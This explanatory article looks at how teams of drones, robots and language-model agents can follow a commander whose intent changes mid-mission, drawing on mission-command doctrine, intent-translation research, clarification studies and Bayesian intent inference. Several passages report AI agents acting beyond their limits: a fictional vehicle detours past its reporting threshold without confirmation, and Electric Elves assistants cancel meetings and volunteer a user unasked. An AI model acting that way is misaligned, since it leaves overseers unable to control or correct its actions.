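# How teams of AI agents can follow a human commander whose intent changes during a mission

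## What is a commander's intent, and how does it change during a mission?

A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants when it ends. Armed forces rely on it so that people who have lost touch with headquarters, or whose instructions no longer fit what they see, can still work towards the same result. Engineers now want machines to do the same. They are building teams of drones, ground robots and software agents that one person can direct. The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is one such project. Like any commander, that person will change course during the work, for example because a new report comes in, the weather turns or a helicopter needs the airspace, and by then the team will be busy with the old instructions. Research on this problem draws on military doctrine, robotics and machine learning, and focuses mainly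 on defence and search and rescue.

### Intent, order and mission command

The U.S. Army's doctrine publication *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) uses the definition of commander's intent shared by the U.S. military services. The intent is "a clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" together with the desired end state, and it should let subordinates achieve the commander's result without further orders even when the plan fails. The end state is a set of conditions, such as where the force stands in relation to the enemy, the terrain and the civilians. A commander may add key tasks, which are the few things the force as a whole must do, each with its own purpose. According to the Army, a statement longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it, and the commander should deliver it in person where possible so that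 they can immediately ask about anything unclear.

An order is an instruction from the commander that assigns a task, a priority or a limit. The intent is the purpose behind it. For example, a commander might order a team to "search the streets east of the river" with the intent to "find everyone the water has trapped before it rises again tonight." Orders and intent are easy to confuse because they usually appear in the same document, but an order can go out of date sooner. If a street becomes impassable, the order to search it can be outdated within a minute, even though the reason for searching it remains the same all night.

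Mission command is the style of command that builds on this difference. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023), commanders direct "what" and "why", and subordinate commanders devise "how". Stenson and Crisco (2019) explain in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* that the Army had also used the term for a function of headquarters and the supporting information systems, until the 2019 revision limited it to the approach to command.

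Other Western militaries hold similar principles, but their lists differ. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) compares the principles of NATO and five national armies. All five national lists include commander's intent, though NATO has no separate entry for it. Mutual trust and shared understanding appear on every list except New Zealand's, while only Australia, Canada and the United States list disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Definitions of intent also differ. Australian doctrine includes the method along with the purpose and end state, while the American definition leaves the method out. This difference matters because a subordinate who treats the method as part of the intent has less freedom to adapt when the method fails.

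The idea is Prussian in origin. The U.S. Army traces it to *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", and to the reforms that followed Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806 (ADP 6-0 misprints the year as 1809). Stahel (2025), in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, disputes that it developed directly from those reforms and dates its beginning to a cabinet order of December 1858, in which Prussia's prince regent told generals to oppose premature intervention by superiors. The German army adopted the principle in its 1888 field manual, and the word *Auftragstaktik* first appeared in print in the 1890s. Opponents feared that complex attacks would fall apart if officers all chose their own way.

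They lost the argument, but they were partly right. The historian Marco Sigg, whose research Stahel summarises, found that senior German commanders of the world wars used the principle to go well beyond their orders, and sometimes against the intent behind them. At lower levels independent action was the exception, partly because radio had improved, and one training document of 1944 put deviation from orders at 5 per cent. A superior who can speak to a subordinate at any moment has less need for the subordinate to act independently, and the same will be true of a drone with a good link.

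### Why the purpose matters as much as the task

Disciplined initiative means acting beyond or against an outdated order to serve the commander's intent. The U.S. Army treats this as a duty, not just a permission. It expects subordinates to follow the order and the plan until these no longer suit the situation, then to act on their own judgement and report when they can. Before departing from the order, they consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. If there is time, they first tell the commander what has changed and what they recommend. If the commander is out of reach, or the opportunity is about to pass, they must depart from the order. When in doubt, they should act if they can do so within the intent.

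Someone who knows only the task can't do any of this. For example, a squad might be ordered to hold a bridge so that ambulances can cross. If a flood destroys the bridge, a squad that was never told about the ambulances can stay where it is or ask for instructions, while one that was told can look for a ford where the ambulances can cross.

A U.S. Air Force publication describes how Lieutenant Colonel Marshall Webb, who had seven helicopters on the American east coast in September 2001, worked for a week under a three-word order from headquarters, "go help Americans". The crews flew in support of medical and rescue teams at the World Trade Center and the Pentagon and asked for no further guidance. The order left out nearly everything, but it was enough because the crews had years of training. The same publication gives an opposite example from Linebacker II, the American bombing of North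 Vietnam in 1972. Planners in Omaha fixed the direction, altitude and exit routes of successive B-52 attacks and disregarded what returning crews told them, and the enemy shot down or damaged 24 of the bombers.

Even so, the Air Force does not recommend initiative everywhere. Nuclear operations and certain cyber and space operations need uniformity, and no subordinate may accept more risk than the commander allows. (Whether a subordinate may refuse an order outright is a debate of its own.)

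Most of this doctrine addresses the case where the situation changes but the intent does not. The U.S. Air Force says that intent "is not static" and calls for continual refinement, but it also holds that mission-type orders work best when the assumptions behind the intent will probably stay valid during execution. If the commander changes the intent while a subordinate is out of contact, the subordinate will be using initiative to pursue a purpose the commander has dropped, and the better they improvise, the further they may go in the wrong direction. Marine Corps doctrine, as the Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) describes it, assumes that degraded communications are a normal condition of war.

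### Agents, teams and policies

In this field, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions, such as a drone with an onboard computer or a program that reads incoming reports and requests supplies. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A programmer can write the policy by hand ("if the battery falls below 20 per cent, fly home"). A computer can also learn one through reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions many times, usually in simulation, and a training procedure makes those that earn a numerical reward more likely. An agent team is a group of robots or software agents that share a task and each choose their own actions.

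A language-model agent gets all or part of its policy from a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate suitable replies. The surrounding software gives the model instructions, the latest observations and a list of available actions. The model replies with a choice, and the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Giving such an agent a new order can be as simple as adding a sentence to that text, though the sentence may not have the effect the commander wanted. A hand-written policy, or one learned through reinforcement learning, can respond to an order only if its designers provided an input for it. For example, a drone whose policy takes in only a map and a battery level cannot respond to "Prioritise the school".

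It is not settled how much of mission command carries over to machines. Hepworth and colleagues, following an earlier assessment by Bunker, conclude that mutual trust does not, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine cannot return it. They conclude that competence does, and so does risk acceptance, because machines can quantify risk. Their answer is "yes and no", depending on context, for the four principles that a change of intent puts under strain: shared understanding, intent, orders and disciplined initiative.

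A fictional story in the same work shows the behaviour that Hepworth and colleagues hope for. A commander sends an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to report and recommend what to do if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 per cent, and it only reports the delay. Then a fallen tree blocks the way. The detour will add 7 per cent, but the vehicle's message about it fails to get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway round.

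This is a story, so it isn't evidence that a machine can do this. The plot also makes the vehicle's decision easier, because the limit it exceeded was on delay, and the commander cared about delay mainly for the soldier's sake. If the limit had been the edge of a minefield or another unit's line of fire, following the same reasoning could have killed the patient. So an agent needs some record of which limits it may break to achieve the commander's purpose.

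### The flooded town

Suppose three drones, A, B and C, and a ground robot are searching a town's east bank after a flood. The commander has told them the purpose, which is to find people trapped by the water and pass their positions to the rescue boats. The one limit is that the team must stay out of a corridor that helicopters are using. At minute 12 the commander says, "Prioritise the school." Drone C is out of radio contact and does not receive the order. The commander does not repeat the corridor limit, but it still applies, and the shortest flight to the school crosses the corridor.

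A limit like this, which was set earlier and still applies after the objective changes, is called a retained constraint. Commanders seldom restate every such limit, and human crews seldom need them to. A helicopter pilot wouldn't take the word "school" in a new order to mean that the corridor was now open, but a planning program might if each new order overwrites the last.

### Kinds of change

McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, a proposal from the US Army's research laboratory, imagine staff officers who revise an AI planner's work as a battle goes on. The staff restate objectives, add constraints, and raise or lower the importance of one objective against another. A simple planner of this type could score each plan as

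score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

where each *g* is the planner's estimate of how far the plan achieves one goal, each *w* is the weight of that goal, and the planner considers only plans that break no limit. A change during a mission can then touch the goals, the weights, the limits, the facts behind the estimates, or the question of who may alter any of these.

A commander who says "Stop the search and find where the levee has broken" replaces the objective, so the old goals no longer count. Any drone that keeps looking for survivors is doing obsolete work, meaning work for an objective the commander has withdrawn.

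"Prioritise the school" is most naturally read as changing only the order of priorities. Suppose the school and the remaining streets each had a weight of 1, and the school now has a weight of 3. The drones go to the school first and then return to the streets, which still count. If an agent interpreted the order as replacing the earlier goal, it would give the streets a weight of 0 and stop after finishing the school. Both readings can produce the same flight path for the first few minutes, so the commander may not notice anything wrong until the drones fail to return to the streets.

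Commanders also add and lift limits. McDowell and colleagues give the example of an instruction to keep 800 to 1000 metres above mountain terrain. In the flooded town, the commander might close a second corridor, or open the first once the helicopters have gone. Missing a new limit is much more serious than missing the lifting of one, because the drone may hit a helicopter rather than just waste time on a longer route.

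The situation can change while the intent stays the same. In July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers over Sicily, far from where they were supposed to form a buffer ahead of the seaborne landing. According to the U.S. Army, small groups cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked any enemy positions they found, and the defenders mistook them for a much larger force. The paratroopers didn't need a new order because their purpose hadn't changed. Similarly, if rising water cuts off a street that the ground robot was about to search, the robot has to change its route but not its purpose.

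Authority can also pass to someone else. The U.S. Army recounts an attack in the Argonne forest in October 1918 in which a platoon's lieutenant fell and a sergeant took over, then sent a party behind the German machine guns. Gunfire killed six of that party and wounded three, and Corporal Alvin York, the highest-ranking soldier still unhurt, took charge of the remaining seven. Command passed to a new person more than once that morning, while the aim stayed much the same. In the flooded town, a regional coordinator might relieve the commander at minute 20. The agents would then have to accept orders from the coordinator and stop accepting them from the first commander, even if the search did not change. Soldiers can use rank to decide who takes over, but a team of agents has only the rule of succession that its designers or operators have given it.

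The scoring formula helps tell these cases apart, but it omits the commander's purpose, which doctrine treats as the most important part of intent. Its weights and limits record what the commander values at the moment, but not why. Suppose drone A, on its way to the school, films people on the roof of a clinic that isn't included in any of the formula's goals. The formula gives finding them no value, even though the commander's purpose is to find people trapped by the water.

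### What can go wrong at minute 12

The three-word order can fail in several ways. Drone A may misunderstand its meaning and take "prioritise" as "search nothing else". If the commander sends the boats towards the school without saying anything, the agents may not detect that the aim has changed. The change may not reach the whole team, so drone C carries on with the old plan while A and B divide up the school as if C were on its way. B may acknowledge the message but keep flying its old route, when the commander needs adoption, which means replacing the old objective with the new one. If a police officer on the same channel tells the team to leave the school and go to the hospital, the agents have to work out whether the officer has the authority to redirect them. A may also disagree with the order because its camera shows an empty school and a crowded roof two streets away. It must then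 either object or show deference, which means giving way to the commander's decision against its own estimate. A coordination failure is the loss that results when team members act on different objectives, plans or information, and it can happen even when every agent faithfully follows the last order it received. These faults need different repairs, because a perfect radio link would bring drone C back into the team but would also spread A's mistake to B and C if A misread the order and passed its reading on.

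## How can agents interpret an ambiguous order, and when should they ask?

When "Prioritise the school" reaches drone A at minute 12, the drone is partway through searching its sector of the town. The commander may want it to leave at once, or to finish the sector first. Human subordinates also misjudge what a commander wants. *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) recounts a field experiment by Shattuck in which battalion commanders wrote orders that included a statement of intent, and their company commanders planned from them. Shattuck then sent the company commanders one report that their task was blocked and another that they had finished it early, and asked what they would do. The battalion commanders accepted only 17 of the 32 responses as matching their intent, and six of those were poor matches. Pairs who had worked together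 for longer did no better, and some pairs disagreed about what "delay" meant.

### From words to goals and limits

A planning program needs weighted goals and a list of limits, as in the scoring formula above, so a person or another program has to translate the commander's words into these. For drone A, the result might be a higher weight for the school, with the weight for the streets and every limit unchanged. Only the school comes directly from the order, while raising its weight and leaving everything else unchanged are interpretations.

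Engineers used to avoid the problem by giving each permitted command its own routine. According to *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025), this required a lot of manual design and could not handle ambiguous intent. In *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2023) instead trained a model to translate descriptions of strategy into goals and constraints, using the board game Risk. They showed 230 participants a map with the opponents' troops already in place. Each participant placed 14 troops, rated six goals (such as "maximize battles") from −100 to 100, chose up to eight constraints (such as "I must have troops on Red"), and then described the strategy in ordinary language. This produced 1,053 examples, with descriptions averaging 99 words.

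The model was a version of RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, very small by current standards. It took in the description and the troop placements. For each goal it chose one of five bands, from strongly against to strongly in favour, and it filled the eight constraint slots from a list of 190 possibilities, including "none". Players had listed their constraints in no particular order, so the training procedure paired the model's constraints with the player's as closely as possible before comparing them. Because they had only a thousand examples, Tambwekar and colleagues also generated 4,000 artificial descriptions from templates and added paraphrases.

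They tested the model on 30 descriptions it had not seen. For comparison, 114 other people and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, interpreted descriptions from the same set.

| Interpreter | Goals correct (of 6) | Constraints correct (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The model beat the people, but they were strangers who had just had a tutorial on the task, not a crew who knew their commander. The model also got fewer than half of the goals right. The rating scale probably caused some of the errors, since one player might give a goal 60 where another would give it 90. The descriptions may also have been easier to read than real orders, because the players wrote them just after filling in the form and could borrow its wording. Most importantly for a changing mission, the model translated each strategy only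 once. Tambwekar and colleagues left for future work a version in which players could revise their strategy during the game.

Later systems mostly use a general language model with written instructions. Many translate commands into temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. "Always stay out of the corridor, and at some point search the school" becomes

G ¬corridor ∧ F school

where G means "at every moment", F means "at some moment" and ¬ means "not". To say "finish the sector first", the translator adds ¬school U sector, or "not the school until the sector is done". To say "leave now", it needs a deadline, which a variant called signal temporal logic can express as F[0,5] school, "reach the school within five minutes". Either formula is exact. If the language model picks the wrong one, the drone will carry out the wrong order perfectly.

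*Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) describes a language model that interprets new instructions throughout the mission. It sorts each one by type (add a task, update an obstacle or change a priority), extracts details such as positions, and passes the result to the planner. It can also ask follow-up questions and show the operator its interpretation for confirmation. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), people check a robot swarm's work at three stages: what the system has detected, how it has divided the task, and which robot gets which part. A check at the second stage would catch A's mistake before the drone flew anywhere, if the commander had time to look.

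A translator can also err by adding things the commander never mentioned. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system for planning spacecraft rendezvous, guards against this by prompting the language model to extract only the stated intent, as priorities and hard constraints, and leave everything else blank. This rule suits the flooded town as long as the software treats a blank as "no change". The order "Prioritise the school" would leave the airspace limits field blank, and a planner that replaced the old form with the new one would lose the helicopter corridor, even though the language model had made no mistake.

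Some of what a commander wants is not in the text of the order. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a proposal for military planning software, distinguishes the higher commander's intent and the specified tasks, which a program can extract from a written order, from inferred tasks, which a commander has to work out by judgement. For example, if the school is to come first, somebody may need to find a place there for the boats to land.

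### Models that include how to do the work

Even with the same goal and limits, agents can carry out an order in different ways. Two drones could both search the school, one flying high and fast and the other low and slowly. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, argues that most research on intent inference concerns what an operator wants to do and neglects how they want the team to do it. Schneider's model, Operationalized Intent, combines a ranked list of competing quality goals, such as "maximize time on station" or "maximize maneuverability", with a list of execution constraints. A constraint is normal when it isn't currently limiting the agents, enforced when it is, and overridden when the operator has told the agents to ignore it. An operator can override only soft constraints. A minimum safe altitude, for example, has to be soft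 so that the aircraft can land.

Designers fix both lists before the mission, and only the ranks and statuses change during it. This works well for constraints that must stay in force, because re-ranking the goals doesn't change the corridor's status. However, ranks give only the order of the goals, so a planner that adds up weighted scores would still need to know how much more the first goal matters than the second.

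There is some evidence from people that communicating priorities helps. Holder reports an experiment by Winner and colleagues in which commanders' statements that set out priorities, for example on risk and cost, led to better shared interpretation and adaptability than statements that prescribed courses of action.

Schneider tested the model with four pilots and three sensor operators from a US drone squadron, who had an average of 1,489 flight hours. Each flew three simulated missions. The experimenter paused the simulation five to seven times per mission and asked the operator to rank nine quality goals. To compare two rankings, Schneider added up the differences in rank and divided by the largest possible total, which is 40 for nine goals:

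divergence = Σ|rank in A − rank in B| / 40

Identical rankings score 0, and random ones average about 0.67. Swapping the first goal with the last while leaving the others alone gives 0.4.

The operators' priorities changed a lot during a mission. For the typical operator, the two most different rankings within one mission were more than 0.4 apart. The operators also disagreed with each other. Their disagreement was significantly above 0.4 at 12 of the 19 points that Schneider compared, and significantly below it at only two. They nearly always agreed more than chance would predict, but only loosely. They agreed more in familiar situations, such as supporting troops under fire, than in an unusual one where the aircraft began on the wrong side of a thunderstorm with a deadline to meet. The study had only seven operators, but it suggests that an agent trained on what operators in general want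 will often misjudge what the one in charge wants.

Schneider then trained a program to estimate the rankings from the simulator's data. The best version also received the operator's identity and current top goal. About 41 per cent of its estimates were closer to the operator's real ranking than the usual range of disagreement between operators, 43 per cent fell within that range, and 16 per cent were worse. The program relied on the top goal more often than on any other piece of information. One short answer from the operator can therefore be worth a lot of silent observation. (Inferring a change of intent purely from behaviour is a separate problem.)

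*Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated search-and-rescue platform that divides intent more finely, into six levels from "why" to "how". The flood examples below show what each level could contain.

| Level | What it covers | In the flooded town |
|---|---|---|
| Frames (why) | What kind of situation this is | A rescue before the water rises again |
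| Effects (why) | The goals in that situation | Find people at the school |
| Values (what) | Trade-offs and performance limits | Reach the school quickly, or leave no gaps in the sector |
| Generic (what) | Standard plans | Fly there and circle the roof |
| Implementation (how) | Control actions within physical limits | Turn, climb, slow down |
| Physical (how) | Commands, terrain and camera images | The flight controls and the video |

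Schneider would label the trade-offs in the third row "how" instead, but the levels still help to identify which part of an order is ambiguous. "Prioritise the school" is clear about the effect but not about the values, so asking whether the commander wants people found would waste time.

So far the platform has one drone and one ground robot, and there is one worked example. In it, an operator steering the ground robot meets debris, decides to save time by not using the drone, and then prioritizes stability over speed. Prem Maben and colleagues log these decisions and assign each to a level. They are still working on the part that would estimate intent as probabilities and update them as the operator acts, so the example illustrates the levels but doesn't test whether a machine could infer them.

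### Ask, wait or act

Suppose drone A's software could produce such probabilities. It gives "leave now" a probability of 0.7 and "finish the sector first" 0.3. Following the right reading is worth 10 points, following the wrong one is worth 2, and each minute of delay costs 1. If the drone leaves at once, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

If the agent hovers and asks, it will interpret the order correctly but lose a point for every minute it waits, so an answer after *t* minutes is worth 10 − *t*. Asking is better than guessing if the answer comes within 2.4 minutes. That figure is the chance of guessing wrong (0.3) multiplied by the points lost by guessing wrong (8), and decision theorists call it the value of information.

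Instead of hovering, the drone could set off for the school straight away, keeping clear of the corridor, and turn back if the commander says "finish the sector". It loses nothing if "leave now" was right, but otherwise it loses the time spent flying out and back, which is 2 points for each minute before the answer. The average loss is 0.6 points a minute, compared with 1 for hovering. After four minutes, turning back would be no better than carrying on, so the drone would keep going whatever the answer.

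| Answer arrives after | Leave, don't ask | Hover and ask | Set off and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7.6 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| 2 minutes | 7.6 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| 3 minutes | 7.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 5 minutes | 7.6 | 5.0 | 7.6 |

In this example, setting off and asking is never worse than setting off without asking. But the calculation leaves out the commander's attention, which can be the scarcest resource in the operation when several agents have questions at once. The first step also has to be one the drone can undo, such as flying a few hundred metres along a clear street, and not one like entering the helicopter corridor.

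The corridor shows why confidence alone is a poor guide to when to ask. Suppose drone A's software is 95 per cent sure that the new order opens the corridor. Crossing is worth 10 if it is open and −90 if it is closed, because the drone may hit a helicopter. Going round is worth 8 either way. The expected value of crossing is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, which is less than 8, so the drone should go round despite being almost certain. It should stop and ask only if it can expect a reply within 1.9 minutes. An agent that asks only when it is less than 80 per cent sure would ask about the sector, where a mistake does little harm, and fly into the corridor without asking.

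### Why one hand-over is not enough

The calculations above assume that the commander answers. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what happens when a user doesn't, based on Electric Elves, a system of software assistants used in the researchers' group at the University of Southern California. Each user had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. Friday had to choose, for instance, between deciding for itself whether its user would make a meeting on time and asking the user.

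In the first version, Friday learned from examples which decisions to leave to the user. After handing one over, it waited indefinitely for an answer while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One Friday then ran out of time and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, and it also cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Another Friday put off a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its rule didn't account for the nuisance to everybody else.

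Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent in a team should plan a sequence of steps, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy, rather than choose once between asking and acting. In their notation, H(5)A means "give the human five minutes, then let the agent decide". A third kind of step, D, buys time by changing the arrangements with the rest of the team, for example by postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. HDA means that the agent asks the human, postpones if no answer comes, and finally decides for itself. Drone A could carry out D by telling the rescue boats that it will reach the school four minutes later than planned.

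The expected value of giving someone control is

∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

Here P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time *t*, Q(t) is the expected quality of the decision, and W(t) is the loss to the team from waiting that long. For a longer strategy, the agent evaluates each stage this way and adds the results. It should take back control when the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the human's decision over its own.

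Under that rule, if each minute of waiting does the same harm and an answer is as likely in the next minute as it was in the last, an agent that was right to start waiting is right to continue, however long it has waited. A time limit makes sense when the harm per minute grows or when silence makes an answer less likely. Both are plausible in a flood, where the water is rising and a silent commander may have lost the radio link. Suppose drone A hovers for one minute and the chance of a reply at the end of that minute is *q*. Then H(1)A is worth 6.6 + 2.4*q*, which is better than leaving at once only if *q* is above about 0.42.

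Scerri and colleagues also showed that the best strategy depends on the situation. Gaining extra time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because a user who answers quickly doesn't need it and one who never answers can't use it. Their users took about five minutes to respond at a workstation and about an hour on a handheld device, so Friday needed different strategies as its user moved around the building.

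The second version of Friday computed its strategies with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a series of choices whose outcomes are uncertain. The method penalized a fourth postponement of the same meeting heavily enough to rule it out. Users could also set their own rules, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime or always asking when they were in the office. Ten people used Electric Elves heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, Friday made at least half of the postponements without being told to. The researchers considered its decisions consistently sensible, but they were assessing their own system, and some of them used it. A rescue commander would also find it harder to estimate the harm of waiting than an office worker whose colleagues are sitting in a meeting room.

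### Command by negation

Navies use command by negation, in which a subordinate reports what they are about to do "unless otherwise directed" and, without needing a reply, does it unless the superior objects. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre treats this as essentially the same as "command by veto", which it defines as authority delegated within defined limits and exercised in the presence of the officer who delegated it, to speed up decisions.

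Drone A could send a message like "Leaving for the school now, going round the corridor, unless you object." The drone moves just as it would if it set off and asked, but the commander needs to reply only if it has misread the order, which on the figures above is three times in ten. This could save the commander a good deal of attention when several agents report at once.

The weakness of command by negation is that silence can mean either consent or a dead radio. In Hepworth and colleagues' story, the ground vehicle began its detour after its message had failed to get through, so the commander had no chance to object before it started. An agent that uses this method should check that its message arrived and have a separate rule for when it can't confirm this. Drone C can't use the method because it is out of contact. The limits of the delegation also matter. An agent can reasonably announce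 a change of route with "unless you object", but that is a poor way to announce that the drone is about to enter the corridor.

### When language-model agents ask

Most of the recent evidence on asking for clarification comes from language-model agents doing office and software tasks. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues took 84 tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a collection of long tasks with incomplete instructions. They removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at different points, from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through the agent's work. They counted a task as a success if the agent completed it in at least one of three attempts.

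On one set of tasks, agents succeeded 80 per cent of the time when they had the goal from the start and 40 per cent when they never learned it. Supplying the goal 10 per cent of the way through raised success to 78 per cent. Supplying it at 30 per cent raised success only to 50 per cent, and by 70 per cent it made no difference. Details about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway. This fits a bound that Gulati and colleagues propose, in which late information can help at most with the share of the work that didn't already depend on it.

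Late clarification still helped when the missing information was a constraint. In a set of code-repair tasks with constraints removed, agents that learned the missing rule 90 per cent of the way through succeeded 68 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for those that never learned it. This contradicts the statement in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. So it may be worth asking about a limit even late in the job. A drone has less opportunity than a coding agent to use a late answer, because it can't undo a flight it has already made through the corridor.

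When the models decided for themselves whether to ask, they asked too late or not at all. Each model had 100 sessions on incomplete tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of them, first asking 43 per cent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as over-asking, which seems harsh because every task had something missing, although some gaps were harmless. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates are probably out of date.

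*AM-Bench* (2026) separates missing information from ambiguous information. It estimates that clarifying an unclear goal would raise agents' success by about 15 percentage points but do little to stop them breaking constraints. The gain was 17 points larger when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. One likely reason is that a missing goal is easier to notice than a second meaning. If so, agents may not realise they need to ask about an order like "Prioritise the school", which looks complete.

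Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to ask when unsure either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained a model with two rewards, one based on whether it asked when the query really was ambiguous, and the other on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly scores a question by how far the reply shifts the model's probabilities towards the user's real goal. This score is close to the calculation for drone A, except that it measures what the agent learns and leaves out any harm caused by the delay.

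How often an agent asks about vague instructions is a poor measure of its judgement, because an agent that always asks would score 100 per cent. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering in 84 per cent of all cases, including the clear ones. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in how well they chose.

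Asking more questions does not necessarily bring better results. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask software users only about things that affected the task and that they were likely to be able to answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37 per cent while asking 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants to work within the effort that users choose to spend. It points out that a question with little value in itself can still be worth asking if it leads to a useful second one, but a rescue commander may not have time for a second question. Drone A would do better to ask "Leave now, or finish the sector first? Four minutes left here" than "Please clarify the order," because the first version asks only for the commander's preference and tells them how much of the sector is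 left, which they probably don't know.

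## How can agents notice a change of intent that nobody announces?

People sometimes change their plans without telling anyone, which leaves an agent with no new order to ask about. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mason laying bricks while a robot mixes the mortar. A rainstorm forces the crew indoors to put up drywall, and the site is too noisy for the mason to explain. The robot keeps mixing unneeded mortar until it sees the mason reach for drywall screws, its only way of learning that the job has changed.

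Suppose the commander in the flooded town never says "Prioritise the school" but starts calling up camera views near it at minute 12. Software can record such behaviour, but working out what it means is harder. The search-and-rescue platform built by Prem Maben and colleagues logs which cameras the operator selects, which sensors they switch on and which routes they commit to.

### Bayes' rule with a chance of switching

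Intent inference usually starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each. After each cue, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities:

P(goal | cue) = P(cue | goal) × P(goal) / P(cue)

A cue raises the probability of whichever goal would have made it more likely. Suppose drone A's software puts the probability that the school is the main aim at 0.05. The commander opens a view near the school in 80 per cent of minutes if it is the main aim, and in 20 per cent if it is not. One such view raises the probability to (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 0.17. A second raises it to 0.46 and a third to 0.77.

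This calculation assumes that the aim never changes, so old evidence counts as much as new. If the commander had first spent ten minutes looking only at the streets, it would take 13 minutes of school views to bring the school above 0.5, and by then the drone would have done a lot of work the commander no longer wanted.

A hidden Markov model fixes this by adding a chance that the goal switches at each step. (The goal is "hidden" because the drone sees only its effects.) Let the chance be 0.05 a minute in either direction. If *p* is the current probability of the school, the software first allows for a switch,

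p′ = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)

and then applies Bayes' rule to the new cue:

new p = 0.8p′ / (0.8p′ + 0.2(1 − p′))

| School view | Probability before | After allowing for a switch | After the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Third | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

Now, however long the street-watching lasts, three school views in a row afterwards bring the probability to about 0.84.

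People seem to reason in a similar way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, and paused each one to ask how likely each goal was. A model in which the goal could change had a correlation of 0.97 with their answers, against 0.82 for a model with a fixed goal. A rule that considered only the latest move reached 0.96, so earlier moves usually made little difference. They mattered when the latest move fitted two goals equally well. If the figure had earlier walked round a wall instead of through a gap that led straight to one of the goals, people thought that goal less likely.

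Baker and colleagues then showed 16 people the whole path and asked what the figure had wanted at an earlier point. The switching model correlated with their answers at 0.95, and the fixed-goal model at 0.57. These correlations measure agreement with human observers, who can also be wrong about a goal.

The switch chance controls how quickly older actions lose weight in the model. When it is near 0, the model weights old and new actions almost equally, and when it is near 1, only the latest action counts. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks* (2022) uses a single probability that a factory worker keeps the same intention and divides the remainder equally among the alternatives. These include tasks the worker has already done, because the worker may have to repeat one after the robot fails at its part. A rescue team's model would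 also need to include completed tasks, since a commander may send drones back to a street they have already searched.

If no cues arrive, the probability in the drone example drifts towards 0.5 and reaches 0.34 after ten minutes. For drone C, which is out of contact, that is a reasonable warning that its orders may be out of date, but a poor reason to fly to the school.

### False alarms and delay

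The drone has to decide how sure it must be that the commander's aim has changed. For simplicity, suppose it counts consecutive minutes in which the commander looks near the school, instead of tracking the probability. Even if the aim hasn't changed, the commander still looks there in one minute out of five.

| The drone infers a change after | Average time until a false alarm | Average delay after a real change |
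|---|---|---|
| 1 view | 5 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 2 views in a row | 30 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 3 views in a row | 155 minutes | 4.8 minutes |

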